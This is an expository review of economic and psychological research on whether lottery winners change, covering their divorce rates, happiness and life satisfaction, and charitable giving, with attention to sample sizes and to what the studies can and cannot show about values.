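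These lasting changes are still compatible with stable values. Someone who wanted two children but could afford only one may have the second after a win, and someone who always wanted a shorter working week can now afford it. Evidence that a win does more than speed up existing plans is therefore not necessarily evidence that values changed. Registers cannot show whether a winner had hoped for another child before the draw.

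Divorce is the most ambiguous case. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that the money hastened the end of marriages that were already failing, which would explain why the effect on women's divorce rates disappears within ten years. But a prize might also end a marriage that would otherwise have lasted, by making life alone affordable or by starting quarrels over how to spend it. Or the winner might have come to want something different from a husband.

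If winners divorced only because their feelings had changed, more winners would probably be divorced after ten years. The Swedish data do not show this, though the long-run estimate is imprecise. The pattern across American states also suggests that money matters more than any change in feeling, since winners have no obvious reason to fall out of love more often where judges have more discretion. This evidence is not conclusive, because a winner who had changed her mind about her husband would also find it easier to leave in a state where she could keep the money.

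## Happiness and satisfaction after a win

Registers can show whether a winner divorced, but researchers have to ask winners how they feel about their lives. The most famous attempt is still the Illinois study of 1978. Many people who have never heard of it can repeat its supposed lesson, that winning the lottery does not make anyone happier.

### Twenty-two winners in Illinois

*Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, covered 22 lottery winners, 22 people from the same areas and 29 people paralyzed in accidents. The winners had won between one and eighteen months earlier, and their prizes averaged $1.18 million in 2011 dollars. Everyone rated their past, present and expected future happiness, and how much they enjoyed several everyday pleasures.

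The winners were not significantly happier than the people who had not won, and the two groups rated their past and future happiness similarly. The winners took significantly less pleasure in everyday events. The paralyzed group rated their present happiness lower than the other two groups did, but still above the middle of the scale, and expected to be about as happy as the others within a couple of years.

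Brickman and Donald Campbell's 1971 theory of the "hedonic treadmill" predicted results like these. It holds that people's expectations rise as their lives improve, so they end up no happier than before, a process psychologists call hedonic adaptation. The 1978 study proposed two ways this might happen to lottery winners. Ordinary pleasures might seem dull compared with the thrill of the win, and the new pleasures that money buys might lose their appeal as winners get used to them. Journalists often repeat the result without mentioning how few people took part or how they were recruited. In The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident*, the writer asks whether a lottery can buy happiness and answers "No" based on this study.

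The Illinois study was too small to show whether winners were happier than their neighbors. With 22 people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.3 standard deviations (SD), the square root of 1/22 + 1/22, so it could easily be off by half an SD in either direction. Lindqvist and colleagues converted the result to their own scale and got 0.014 SD per $100,000, or about 0.17 SD for the average prize. The confidence interval for that prize runs from roughly −0.41 to 0.74 SD, so the winners could have been somewhat less happy than their neighbors or much happier.

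The Swedish estimate for happiness is 0.016 SD per $100,000, almost the same as the Illinois one. If it is right and the effect is proportional to the prize, a typical Illinois win raised happiness by about 0.19 SD. The Illinois study had roughly a 10% chance of detecting an effect that small. It would have needed about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance.

The comparison was also unfair in ways that more interviews would not have fixed. The psychologists found their controls in phone books, so they compared winners with ordinary residents rather than with lottery players who had lost. Nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won, so the psychologists had to rely on the winners' memories of it, and such memories are unreliable. The paralyzed group remembered a happier past than the other groups did, probably because of nostalgia.

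The finding on everyday pleasures concerns what people enjoy, which is closer to their values than a general rating of happiness. However, a significant result from a sample this small is likely to overstate the effect, and the winners may have taken less pleasure in ordinary things even before they won. The Swedish survey hints at the opposite, since large winners seemed slightly more satisfied with their spare time, although the confidence interval just includes zero.

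### British winners two years later

Panel surveys interview the same people every year, so they record how winners felt before the win. *Money and Mental Wellbeing* (Gardner and Oswald, 2006) used 137 wins from a British panel survey, all of £1,000 or more and half below £2,000. It measured mental health with the General Health Questionnaire, which has twelve questions on matters such as lost sleep, strain and self-confidence. In the version used, scores run from 0 to 36, a higher score means more strain, and healthy people usually score between 10 and 13.

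In the year of the win, the winners' strain rose by about half a point more than that of other people, though this may be chance. But between two years before the win and two years after it, the winners' strain score fell by 1.22 points, while the scores of people who won nothing or less than £1,000 rose by almost 0.2. Gardner and Oswald therefore put the benefit at 1.4 points, with a standard error of 0.5. To show that this is substantial, they compare it with the death of a husband or wife, which raises strain by about 5 points.

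That comparison also gives a reason to doubt the result, since it is hard to believe that a £2,000 prize does more than a quarter as much good as widowhood does harm. Gardner and Oswald also found no significant relationship between the size of the prize and the size of the improvement among their winners, which they attribute to the small sample. Households with above-average incomes appeared to gain more than poorer ones (1.9 points against 1.0), the opposite of what we would expect if money relieved people's worries, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

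Apouey and Clark (2013), in *Winning Big But Feeling No Better?*, extended this work to 1997–2008 and to 6,434 winners, whose wins averaged £245. They compared each winner with the same person in other years. Larger prizes were associated with better mental health, most clearly in whether people felt reasonably happy. Winners also became more satisfied with life, but their self-rated general health did not improve. Apouey and Clark suggest that the mental benefits and the harm from changed habits cancel out, because people who won more went to pubs and clubs more often, and the smokers among them smoked more cigarettes.

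Heavier smoking and more evenings in the pub after a win don't necessarily show that money corrupts. A smoker who had been rationing cigarettes to save money can smoke more after she wins without liking cigarettes any more than before. Apouey and Clark found no significant increase in the chance of being a smoker, which also suggests that winners did more of what they already did.

Both British studies found a benefit only after about two years. Apouey and Clark mention a similar delay in Germany, where Oswald and Winkelmann found in 2008 that winners became more satisfied with their finances only three years after the win. Oswald and Winkelmann argue that people enjoy money only when they feel they deserve it, and that winners need time to persuade themselves that they do. If so, winners start out believing that money should be deserved and feeling that their prize is not. During the delay,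 they may find a reason to think they deserve the prize, or they may gradually stop believing that money has to be deserved. Only the second would be a change in values, and satisfaction ratings cannot show which one happened.

The British results probably exaggerate how much a lottery win raises life satisfaction. They put the effect at 1.37 SD per $100,000 two years after a win, about 37 times the Swedish estimate for 5 to 22 years after. Lindqvist and colleagues think the British samples were too small to measure effects of any plausible size, so the difference between the two estimates is weak evidence that people adapt almost completely.

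The questionnaire's wording also makes adaptation hard to measure. In the British survey, people compare themselves with how they usually are, choosing answers such as "Same as usual" and "Much less than usual". Someone who has slept well for three years since paying off her debts may answer that she is sleeping the same as usual. Her score would then return to normal although she still sleeps better than before the win, and a researcher would mistake the change in her idea of "usual" for adaptation.

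### Winners and neighbors in the Netherlands

The Dutch Postcode Lottery awards prizes to whole neighborhoods. Each week it draws a postal code, which covers 19 households on average, and every participant there wins cash, with a new BMW among the prizes. In *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock*, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues studied the winners and neighbors who had won nothing. In a typical winning code, about a third of households won, and their prize was worth around eight months' income.

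Six months later, the winners were no happier than other people. They had spent more on cars, other durable goods and eating out, and almost all the households that won a BMW had turned it into cash.

The study by Kuhn and colleagues is weak evidence on happiness, although its design is better than that of the British studies because they could compare people in the same lottery and allow for how many tickets they held. Their sample had 223 winners, who won $22,500 on average. Lindqvist and colleagues calculate that the result is compatible with a gain of up to 0.31 SD per $100,000, about twenty times the Swedish estimate for happiness. Six months is also too short to show whether an early gain would last.

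Kuhn and colleagues found no drop in happiness among people who missed out on a windfall in their street. A drop would be expected if people judged their lives mainly by comparison with the family next door. These neighbors did spend more on cars and on renovating the outside of their homes, so other people's winnings apparently affected what they bought without making them feel worse. The small sample limits this conclusion too.

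### The Swedish answers

The 2016 Swedish survey covered far more prize money, $277 million among those who replied. Lindqvist and colleagues named four main measures of wellbeing in their plan. Two of them, satisfaction with life as a whole and satisfaction with one's finances, ask for a judgment. The third, mental health, concerns feelings, and they measured it with the same twelve-item questionnaire as the British researchers, scored so that higher is better. The fourth, happiness, involves both judgment and feelings. The table gives the effect of each $100,000 won, and the last column adjusts for testing four measures.

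| Measure | Scale | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 1 to 6 | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 | below 0.001 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0 to 10 | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 | 0.026 |
| Happiness | 0 to 10 | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 | 0.396 |
| Mental health | 12 to 48 | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 | 0.396 |

Winners were slightly more satisfied with their lives than matched controls, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Life satisfaction rose by about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for each $100,000 won, so a prize of $500,000 would raise it by roughly a third of a point. Lindqvist and colleagues compare this with a German study of commuters and conclude that $100,000 does about as much for long-run wellbeing as cutting 25 to 40 minutes from a daily commute. Losing a job, marrying, divorcing, having a child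 or losing a spouse all have larger effects within the first year, but over the long run most of those effects are closer in size to the prize's effect.

The effect on happiness was less than half as large as the effect on life satisfaction, a statistically significant difference. The gap surprised the researchers because people's ratings of the two are highly correlated (0.86). It narrowed when they left out the largest prizes. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported a similar pattern for income in 2010. Above a certain income, people with more money judge their lives to be better but do not feel better from day to day.

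The rise in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, it was 0.058 SD per $100,000, compared with 0.037 for the whole sample. If winners were slowly returning to their old level, the figure for early winners should have been lower. However, chance did not decide the year in which people won, so early winners may have differed from later ones in ways that affect the comparison. Because nobody in the sample had won less than five years before the survey, it cannot show whether winners were much happier at first and then lost most of the gain. The result does count against the strong form of the treadmill theory, in which people return fully to their earlier level of satisfaction.

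Most of the gain seems to come from worrying less about money or getting more satisfaction from having it. When Lindqvist and colleagues compared people who were equally satisfied with their finances, the effect of the prize on overall life satisfaction shrank by 73%. They also asked about health, spare time, friends, relatives, home, neighborhood and society, and could rule out an effect on any of these as large as the one on finances. They had not planned these analyses, and the 73% figure may be misleading because a person's mood on the day affects their answers about both finances and life overall.

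The researchers found few signs that the effect differed between groups. Of 20 comparisons, such as men with women or early winners with late ones, two were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one on average. In one of the two, lump-sum winners gained more life satisfaction than winners of monthly payments, so again there is no sign that receiving a large sum at once leads to regret. But the monthly winners had won more on average, so the difference may only mean that the first dollars add more satisfaction than later ones.

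### Winners compared with people who earn more

People with higher incomes report greater wellbeing in almost every survey, but, as with mortality, health or schooling may explain this gradient more than money does. To test this, Lindqvist and colleagues converted prizes into yearly income over 20 years. They then compared the effect of that income on wellbeing with the income gradient among respondents who had won less than $20,000, whose incomes the lottery had barely changed.

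The effect of prize money on happiness and mental health was only about a third of the gradient between richer and poorer Swedes. Most of that gradient must therefore have other causes, such as good health, which makes it easier both to earn and to be cheerful. For satisfaction with life and with finances, the effect of the prize was about as large as the gradient. On a logarithmic income scale, the estimate implies that doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.26 SD, compared with a difference of 0.24 to 0.35 SD among people who simply earn different amounts.

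The match did not hold in the poorest third of the sample, where prizes had smaller effects on every measure than the gradient would suggest. This may be because low incomes often come with illness or unemployment, which a prize doesn't remove. These comparisons depend on how long winners make the money last, and Lindqvist and colleagues call them reasonable approximations at best.

### Satisfaction as a clue to values

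A rating of life satisfaction is a judgment, and people need a standard to make it. We can write a simple version as

s = b(w − k).

Satisfaction can be modeled as depending on the gap between a person's standard of living and the one they regard as normal or sufficient, and on how much that gap matters to them. A prize raises their standard of living. If what they regard as normal and how much the gap matters to them don't change, satisfaction rises and stays higher as long as the money lasts. If what they regard as normal rises by as much as their standard of living, satisfaction returns to its old level, an effect known as the hedonic treadmill.

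The Swedish winners were still more satisfied many years later, so on this model their standards had not caught up completely, though they may have risen part of the way. If satisfaction rose by 0.10 SD per $100,000 just after the win, the later figure of 0.037 SD would mean that standards had closed 63% of the gap. If the first rise was also 0.037 SD, standards had not moved at all. Both are possible because there are no answers from the first five years.

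Even a complete return to the old level of satisfaction would not prove that people's values had changed. A winner who has always wanted a comfortable home might once have thought two rooms were enough and, after ten years in a house, think she needs four. She still wants comfort for its own sake, but her idea of how much counts as comfortable has changed. Her satisfaction might also fade because she no longer notices the garden, although she would be very upset to lose it. Both kinds of adaptation can leave values unchanged, so the treadmill theory is not a theory of changing values.

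A lasting rise in satisfaction also has rival explanations, some of which involve changed values. The most awkward is that winning may have made people care more about money, which would be a larger b in the model. A person who has plenty of money and has come to care more about it would be very satisfied.

The Swedish figures allow a rough check of whether finances matter more to winners than to other people. Across all respondents, people who are one SD more satisfied with their finances are on average 0.46 SD more satisfied with their lives. If finances mattered equally to winners, the 0.067 SD rise in their financial satisfaction should raise their life satisfaction by about 0.031 SD. It actually rose by 0.037 SD, so finances seem to matter about as much to winners as to everyone else. But the confidence interval for life satisfaction reaches 0.064 SD, so we cannot rule out that winners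 care twice as much about their finances as other people do.

Winners might also use the answer scale differently, which could hide a real gain or create a false one. Someone who has stayed in luxury hotels may reserve a 10 for a kind of life she had never imagined, and so rate her own life a 7 although it has improved. Another winner may feel that a person so lucky has no right to complain, and answer 8 when he would once have answered 7 for the same life.

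Gratitude does not appear to explain the results, because it should have raised winners' ratings of almost everything. The clear gains were confined to satisfaction with finances and with life as a whole, while happiness, rated on an almost identical scale, rose much less. The invitation also did not remind winners of their luck. Winners may still feel obliged to say they are satisfied with their finances in particular, even if they worry about money as much as before, and this is harder to rule out.

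A related problem is that the step from 3 to 4 on a satisfaction scale may not represent the same change as the step from 8 to 9. Lindqvist and colleagues tested this by stretching and squeezing the scale in many ways, and the effect of a win on life satisfaction remained. To make it disappear, they would have had to treat the gap between people at the 0.1th and 1st percentiles of satisfaction as over 100 times as large as the gap between people at the 10th and 99.9th. These tests assume that winners and controls use the scale in the same way, so they do not show whether a win changes what people mean by a 7.

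A third possibility is that the pleasure of having been lucky lasts for decades, whatever happens to the money. Most of the comparisons help to rule this out. Scratch-card players who drew $7,000 on television had also won and appeared on the show, so any lasting pleasure from winning would raise their satisfaction as well as that of people who won more. It could explain the result only if larger prizes left a stronger feeling of pleasure.

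The effect of winning on satisfaction with finances was smaller, though still positive, among people who had won longer ago. Their standards may have risen, but they had also spent much of the money by then, which is a good reason to be less satisfied with their finances. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare winners who kept their money with winners who spent it, but those groups may differ in other ways because winners decide for themselves whether to save.

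Satisfaction also reflects only some of what people value. People judge their own lives mostly by what they want for themselves, such as security, comfort and time. A winner who had stopped caring about honesty could be entirely satisfied, and so could one who had been proud of her work, gave it up, and now thinks work is for fools. The wellbeing studies suggest that winners still want some of the things money provides, but the findings are compatible with large changes in what winners think they owe to others.

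### Winners who say they stayed the same

In studies that ask winners about themselves, many describe themselves as the same people they were before, with a little more money. The sociologist Bengt Larsson published *Becoming a Winner But Staying the Same*, an article on Swedish winners, in 2011. *Finding Prosperity as a Lottery Winner*, published by Anna Hedenus the same year, examines how winners present themselves after acquiring sudden wealth. Norwegian researchers had reached a similar view in 1994, calling their winners "cautious realists".

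Independent evidence supports what winners say about their spending. H. Roy Kaplan concluded in 1987 that American winners had not gone on wild spending sprees, and Swedish registers also show winners spending their prizes slowly.

Winners' statements about their own character are much harder to check. A person whose values have changed will judge the change by her new values. If she has become less generous over ten years, she may now think that she was naive before and has simply grown more sensible, and sincerely tell the interviewer that she is the same person. People who change gradually may not notice, and the wins often happened years earlier. The Illinois study showed that people's memories of their earlier lives are unreliable.

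Winners also have a strong motive to say that they have not changed. They know the stories about people who win a fortune, abandon their friends and end up ruined, and they don't want to be seen that way. The subtitle of Hedenus's article refers to "presentations of self", which is a good description of what an interview can capture. A winner who insists that he still drives his old car is telling the interviewer what kind of person he wants to be. That is some evidence about his values, because it shows that he still admires modesty, but a winner who had become vain would also have reason to say it.

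Interviews can detect dramatic changes that winners notice and are willing to talk about, such as a religious conversion or a break with the whole family. If these were common, some winners would probably mention them. But people who feel ashamed of what they did with their money are the least likely to agree to an interview. Matched controls would help here too, since many people who never won may also say they are the same person they were ten years ago.

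## Generosity after a win

Satisfaction ratings are weak evidence of how much winners care about others. Giving is more direct evidence, because winners give up money they could have spent on themselves. A win might make people more selfish or more generous, or they might give what they would have given if they had always had more money.

Researchers look at whether people give, how much they give, and what share of their income they give. These measures can move in opposite directions even if nobody's values change. Suppose 100 people have incomes of $50,000, and 50 of them give $1,000 a year to charity while the rest give nothing. Each person then wins a prize worth $6,000 a year. The original donors still give 2% of their income, so each now gives $1,120, and ten of the others start giving $100 a year. The proportion of people who give has risen from 50% to 60%, and total giving has risen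 from $50,000 to $57,000. But the average donation among donors has fallen from $1,000 to $950, and the average share of income they give has fallen from 2% to 1.7%. A researcher who looked only at donors would wrongly conclude that winning had made people less generous.

### Norwegian winners

The best evidence comes from Norway, where Geys and Sørensen (2025), in *Transitory Income Windfalls and Charitable Giving*, followed people who won between 1993 and 2021 and estimated the effect of the money both soon after a win and years later. Small wins made no meaningful difference to giving. Wins above $10,000 made people more likely to give and raised both the amount they gave and the share of annual income that donors gave away. These increases were long-lasting.

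Norway is a good place to study this because researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory of wins or gifts. Two state-owned companies run all the lotteries, and the tax authorities automatically receive a report of each large prize. Other parties also report charitable gifts to the authorities, as Ring and Thoresen point out in their work on the Norwegian wealth tax, so winners cannot exaggerate their generosity.

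According to Geys and Sørensen (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout*, the lottery records included every prize above 10,000 Norwegian kroner (about $1,000) until 2006, but have included only prizes above 100,000 kroner since 2007. The finding that small wins have no effect must therefore come almost entirely from wins before 2007. Winners are also older, less educated and more often men than other Norwegians, although up to 70% of the population plays at least occasionally.

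Geys and Sørensen show that their results are consistent with people treating a large prize as a long-term addition to their yearly income. For the household that always gives 2% of its income, a $5,000 prize spread over 20 years at 2% interest would add about $300 a year to income and $6 to gifts, an increase too small to notice. Among wins above 100,000 kroner from 2009 to 2021, the median was 250,000 kroner, or roughly $25,000, which would add $30 a year to the household's gifts. The average prize, which a few huge jackpots pull up to about $120,000, would add $144.

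Other evidence suggests that people treat small and large prizes differently. Norwegian households that win less spend a larger share of the prize in the first year than households that win more. Randolph examined ten years of US tax returns in *Dynamic Income, Progressive Taxes, and the Timing of Charitable Contributions* and found that people keep their giving fairly steady when their income changes only temporarily. A winner who sees a $3,000 prize as temporary income would have no reason to change what she gives each year.

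The rise in the share of income given, which seems the strongest sign that winners became more generous, may only reflect how researchers measure income. Norway does not tax lottery prizes as income, and annual income may leave them out. If it does, a household that earns $50,000, wins $100,000 and keeps giving 2% of its income, counting $6,000 of the prize as income that year, will give $1,120. Its share will then appear to rise to 2.24% of its recorded $50,000.

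Unchanged values could also explain why more winners give at all. A household might give 5% of whatever it has left after $30,000 of necessities. On an income of $29,000, it gives nothing. If a prize raises its income to $35,000, it becomes a donor, giving $250 under the same rule. The Norwegian results are therefore weak evidence that winning makes people more generous. They are much better evidence that winning does not make people more selfish, because we would expect a winner who cared less about others to give less, and large winners gave more on all three measures.

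However, tax records show only gifts to registered charities. They do not show when a winner pays off her brother's mortgage, lends a friend money without expecting it back, or stops helping relatives she used to support. If winners replaced informal help with donations, the records would overstate their generosity. The records probably understate it more often, since many people's first thought after winning is to help their family.

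### A home in Ethiopia and a survey fee in the Netherlands

Ethiopia's government allocates some housing by lottery, so winners receive a home instead of cash. Kotsadam and Somville (2024), in *Wealth and charitable giving*, offered winners and losers of a large housing lottery there the chance to donate to charity. Winning made people much wealthier, but winners were no more likely to give than losers. Winners gave slightly more money, but not a larger share of their income. Kotsadam and Somville conclude that in this setting wealth does not affect whether people give, and that people do not become more selfish as they get wealthier.

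In Norway, by contrast, large winners became more likely to give. Owning a home makes a family richer but gives it little cash to spend, so winners may have felt no more able to give than before. The researchers also asked for a donation only once, whereas the Norwegian data cover every registered gift over many years. Someone who donates when a researcher asks may never donate otherwise, which would make winners and losers look more alike. Neither study found that winners gave less.

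Dutch winners seem to have responded to winning itself more than to the money. Kuhn and colleagues paid participants in their study of the Dutch Postcode Lottery a fee for completing a survey, and participants could donate the fee to charity. Kellner, Reinstein and colleagues (2015) report in *Giving and Probability* that winners were more likely than others to donate it, but that winners of larger prizes were no more likely to do so than winners of smaller ones. If wealth were the cause, the biggest winners should have been the most willing to give. Winners may instead have felt that they ought to share their good luck, which they could feel after a small win as well as a large one. But almost anyone can afford to give away a survey fee, and the sample of winners was small, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of prize size.

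### Ten thousand dollars with three months to spend it

Lottery players choose to play, but researchers can also give money to people who never bought a ticket. Dwyer and colleagues (2023), in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, studied 200 people in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors. The recipients spent an average of over $6,400 on purchases that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 donated to charity.

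Charity therefore made up only about a quarter of what they spent on others. If lottery winners behave similarly, tax records leave out most of their generosity. But the $6,400 includes some spending that also benefited the recipients themselves, such as shared dinners or vacations.

The terms of the gift probably also raised the figure. According to Big Think, recipients had to spend all the money within three months, without saving or investing any, and report their purchases. A lottery winner who has bought what she needs can leave the rest in the bank, as most Swedish winners do at first, but a recipient in this experiment had to find something else to buy, and a present for her mother would be an obvious choice. Recipients also knew that the money came from generous strangers, which may have made them want to be generous in turn.

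Dwyer and colleagues tested whether recipients gave only to look good by asking half of them to post their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, those who posted gave an average of $1,954 to charity, and those who did not gave $1,440. That is over a third more, but with about 100 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.154). Even the private group had to report their spending to the researchers, and Dwyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led people to spend, or to say they had spent, in ways that would win approval.

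The gift was worth about 125% of a year's income for recipients in the three poorer countries, compared with 10% in the four richer ones. Recipients in both groups of countries spent a similar share on others, though those in richer countries gave significantly more to charity. This makes it less likely that only people with no pressing needs are generous with a windfall. But the recipients were not typical of their countries. According to Pinker's *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?*, TED, an organization known for its conferences and online talks, recruited them among English-speaking Twitter users by advertising a mystery experiment.

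The experiment shows what people do with a large gift, but not whether the gift changed their values. The 100 people in the comparison group received nothing, so they had no $10,000 to divide between themselves and others. To detect a change, researchers would need to know how the 200 recipients would have wanted to use the money before they received it.

### Promises before the draw

The Charities Aid Foundation's *Give a 'Lotto'* (2019) describes a British poll in which 74% of people said they would give some of their lottery winnings to good causes, and the average person said they would give 28%. In practice, people in Britain give about 0.5% of their income to charity. The respondents may still have been sincere, because a jackpot is far more than anyone needs and so leaves more to give, but their answers didn't commit them to giving anything.

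Kellner, Reinstein and Riener (2018), in *Ex-ante Commitments to "Give if you Win" Exceed Donations After a Win*, ran five experiments with 1,363 people, in laboratories and online, using small lottery prizes of real money. They asked some participants before the draw to commit to donating part of the prize if they won, and asked others only after telling them they had won. People asked before the draw were 23% more likely to donate and committed 25% more money. They gave roughly 19% of the prize, compared with 15% for those asked afterwards, a difference of 3.8 percentage points.

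The result was in the same direction in all five experiments. It was significant at the 1% level in two and only at the 10% level in a third, but the combined result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was largest in the online experiments with non-students, where asking in advance nearly doubled the amount given.

Standard economic theory predicts no gap between what people promise to give if they win and what they give after winning. A person who cares only about how much money she and the charity end up with should make the same decision before and after winning, since the promise takes effect only if she wins. A gap could mean that winning made people value the charity less, but it does not prove this.

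The design makes this hard to establish. Nobody broke a promise, because the researchers collected what people had committed, and different people decided before and after the draw. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the groups had similar values to begin with. The gap shows that the timing of the question affects the answer. A person who wanted to give £4 before the draw may have wanted to give only £3 after it, but the experiments don't show this.

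Kellner and colleagues consider two other explanations. One is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Before the draw, a £20 prize is only a possibility, and promising £4 of it means agreeing to a smaller gain. After the draw, the winner thinks of the £20 as hers, so giving up £4 feels like a loss, even if she cares about the charity as much as she did before.

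The other explanation is that people give partly to show themselves or others that they are generous, and a promise to give if they win costs less on average than a gift of the same size. Suppose a selfish person would pay up to £2 to look generous. If charities always collect the money, a generous person can stand out by giving just over £2. If there is only a 50% chance of winning and having to pay, a selfish person would promise up to £4, because that costs £2 on average, so a generous person has to promise more than £4 to stand out. On this account, people promise more before the draw because promises cost them less, and their values stay the same throughout.

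If this explanation were right, people should also promise more when their income is certain but there is only a 50% chance that the researchers will collect the donation. Kellner and colleagues tested this in the laboratory. In the 2015 version of their study, men promised more in this situation, but women did not. In the 2018 version, which had a larger sample, they report no overall effect of uncertain collection. This counts against the idea that the gap arises mainly because people may not have to keep their promises, though the researchers warn that their laboratory samples had limited power to detect small effects.

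Promises that people can break would be a better test of values, but the evidence on them is mixed. When Kellner and colleagues asked for non-binding commitments in an earlier field experiment, people again promised more before the draw, but they often failed to pay, and the charity did not receive significantly different amounts from the two groups. Other studies differ on how often people break such promises. Anna Breman found in 2011 that donors who agreed to increase their regular gifts two months later rarely backed out, while James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia found in 2016 that people who pledged to give later often did.

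The prizes in these experiments were small. The 2015 field experiment offered a £20 prize, too little to change anyone's life. A lottery could run a much better test by adding a box to its tickets for players to promise part of any prize to charity, an idea Kellner and colleagues mention as a way to raise money. Researchers would then have a record of what winners intended before the draw.

In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, economists tested somewhat larger sums by asking participants to commit a share of a possible prize before a draw. The prize was €5 for 177 people, €100 for 168 and €1,000 for 171. People with larger prizes at stake promised more money but a smaller share, averaging about 20% at €1,000. The number who promised half hardly changed with prize size. The main difference was that many people promised all of a small prize, while nobody or almost nobody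 promised all of €1,000, about a month's pay for people their age. People can easily afford to give away €5, so those who would keep most of €1,000 don't necessarily have different principles.

### Whether people owe more from unearned money

People may also give generously from a windfall because they believe they have a greater obligation to share money that came by luck. Drouvelis, Isen and Marx (2019), in *The Bonus-Income Donation Norm*, tested this with 217 people at the University of Birmingham, mostly students. Participants earned 25 pence for each correct answer to multiplication and word puzzles. They then repeated one of the two tasks, chosen at random. Most people are better at one than the other, so some earned more by luck. The researchers asked whether they wanted to donate any of their earnings to a local children's hospice, then gave each participant an unexpected bonus of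 £1 or £3 and asked again.

Participants who earned more gave hardly any more. A 1% rise in earnings increased giving by less than 0.5%. For the bonuses, the researchers estimated that a 1% rise in income increased giving by more than 1.5%. If people cared only about how much money they had, its source should not have mattered.

In a second experiment, different participants judged how morally appropriate most people would consider various donations. To encourage honest judgments, the researchers entered them in a prize draw if their answers matched the most common ones. Participants thought most people would consider a gift of 50 pence from a £1 bonus at least somewhat appropriate, but would expect at least £1 from a £3 bonus. They considered similar donations appropriate for somebody who had earned £13 through work and somebody who had received a £3 bonus by luck.

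A lottery winner who starts giving more may not have changed her values. She may have believed for decades that lucky people should share, without having much luck of her own. If she then gives away more than she ever gave from her wages, an observer might think the money made her generous, when she is only acting on an old principle for the first time.

The norm is a less convincing explanation for the gap between promises and gifts. The prize is unearned whether people decide before or after the draw, so the norm should require the same donation each time. It could produce a gap only if people stop thinking of the money as luck once they have it. Some evidence from other settings suggests that this can happen. In *People with higher bonuses don't give more to charity* (2014), Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos found that people who received high bonuses tended to credit their own hard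 work even when the bonus was due to luck. They were also less likely to give than people with lower earnings. It is harder to take credit for winning a draw, but winners may still come to feel that they deserve the money. Some economists have suggested this to explain why satisfaction with the money takes years to appear.

Norwegian winners do not seem to have followed the norm closely. If people felt obliged to share a third or a half of a small windfall, winners of $3,000 should have given noticeably more to charity, but Geys and Sørensen found no meaningful effect of wins that small. One likely reason is that laboratory researchers ask for a donation immediately after handing over the bonus, while nobody asks most lottery winners for anything. An obligation to share the prize also doesn't explain well why giving stayed higher among larger winners, since they could have met it with one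 big gift. A better explanation is that they felt richer every year and gave accordingly.

### Whether richer people are less generous

Many people believe that wealth makes people selfish, and some psychologists have claimed to show it. Piff, Stancato and colleagues (2012) reported seven studies in *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*. At a crossroads near San Francisco, drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut in front of others, and at a pedestrian crossing they were less likely to stop. In the laboratory, people led by the researchers to think of themselves as having high social rank took more candy from a jar they believed was for children.

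The traffic studies show at most an income gradient, since the researchers knew only what each driver drove. People who spend a lot on a car may differ from others with the same income, and aggressive drivers may choose aggressive-looking cars. The candy experiment can show cause and effect, but it tested the effect of feeling superior for a few minutes, not of becoming richer.

The results also look less secure than they did in 2012. The psychologist Gregory Francis argued that year that studies with so few participants would not all have succeeded even if the effect were real, so some unsuccessful ones had probably gone unpublished. Jung, Smeets and colleagues repeated both traffic studies in *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023) and did not find that drivers of high-status cars behaved worse.

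Large surveys suggest the opposite of what Piff and colleagues claimed, at least for giving. In *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior*, Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) found that people of higher social class were more likely to donate, gave a larger share of their income and were more likely to volunteer. The differences were small. Some psychologists have since argued that richer people are less generous only where inequality is high, because they feel more entitled to what they have. Schmukle, Korndörfer and Egloff (2019) did not find this pattern in large data sets from the United States, Germany and 30 countries.

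Other studies show that findings on generosity depend heavily on the measure. Using Danish donation records, Benediktson (2018) found that people with low incomes gave a larger share of their income. He suggests this is because Danes have a "standard of giving", a customary amount that people give whatever they earn. If everyone gives $100, that is 0.5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.1% of a $100,000 income, so the poor look five times as generous by this measure. He also warns against applying American findings on giving to Europe, or the reverse.

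PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* (2022) describes a study by Ulf Liebe, Nicole Schwitter and Andreas Tutić, which found that people of high status were altruistic with their money but selfish with their time. The same values could explain both results. A well-paid lawyer's hour is worth a lot of money and €100 is a trivial sum to her, so she may prefer to help by writing a check. Because €100 is also trivial to a millionaire, it is hard to conclude much from Maastricht University's *Millionaires are happy to give*, which reports that more than 600 Dutch millionaires gave away an average of €71.40 out of €100.

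Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) tried to remove this problem in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment*. They delivered envelopes addressed to someone else to rich and poor households in a Dutch city and counted how many the households passed on. The households did not know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to try to impress a researcher. Some envelopes visibly contained cash, while others held a bank transfer card that only the addressee could use. Rich households were considerably more likely to pass the envelopes on.

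In an earlier version of the study, the three economists found no difference in how much rich and poor people cared about others, once they allowed for how much the money mattered to each household and for the pressures of poverty. They wrote that the main difference was that the rich have more money. Cash is more tempting to someone who is short of it, and poverty leaves people with less attention for a stranger's mail.

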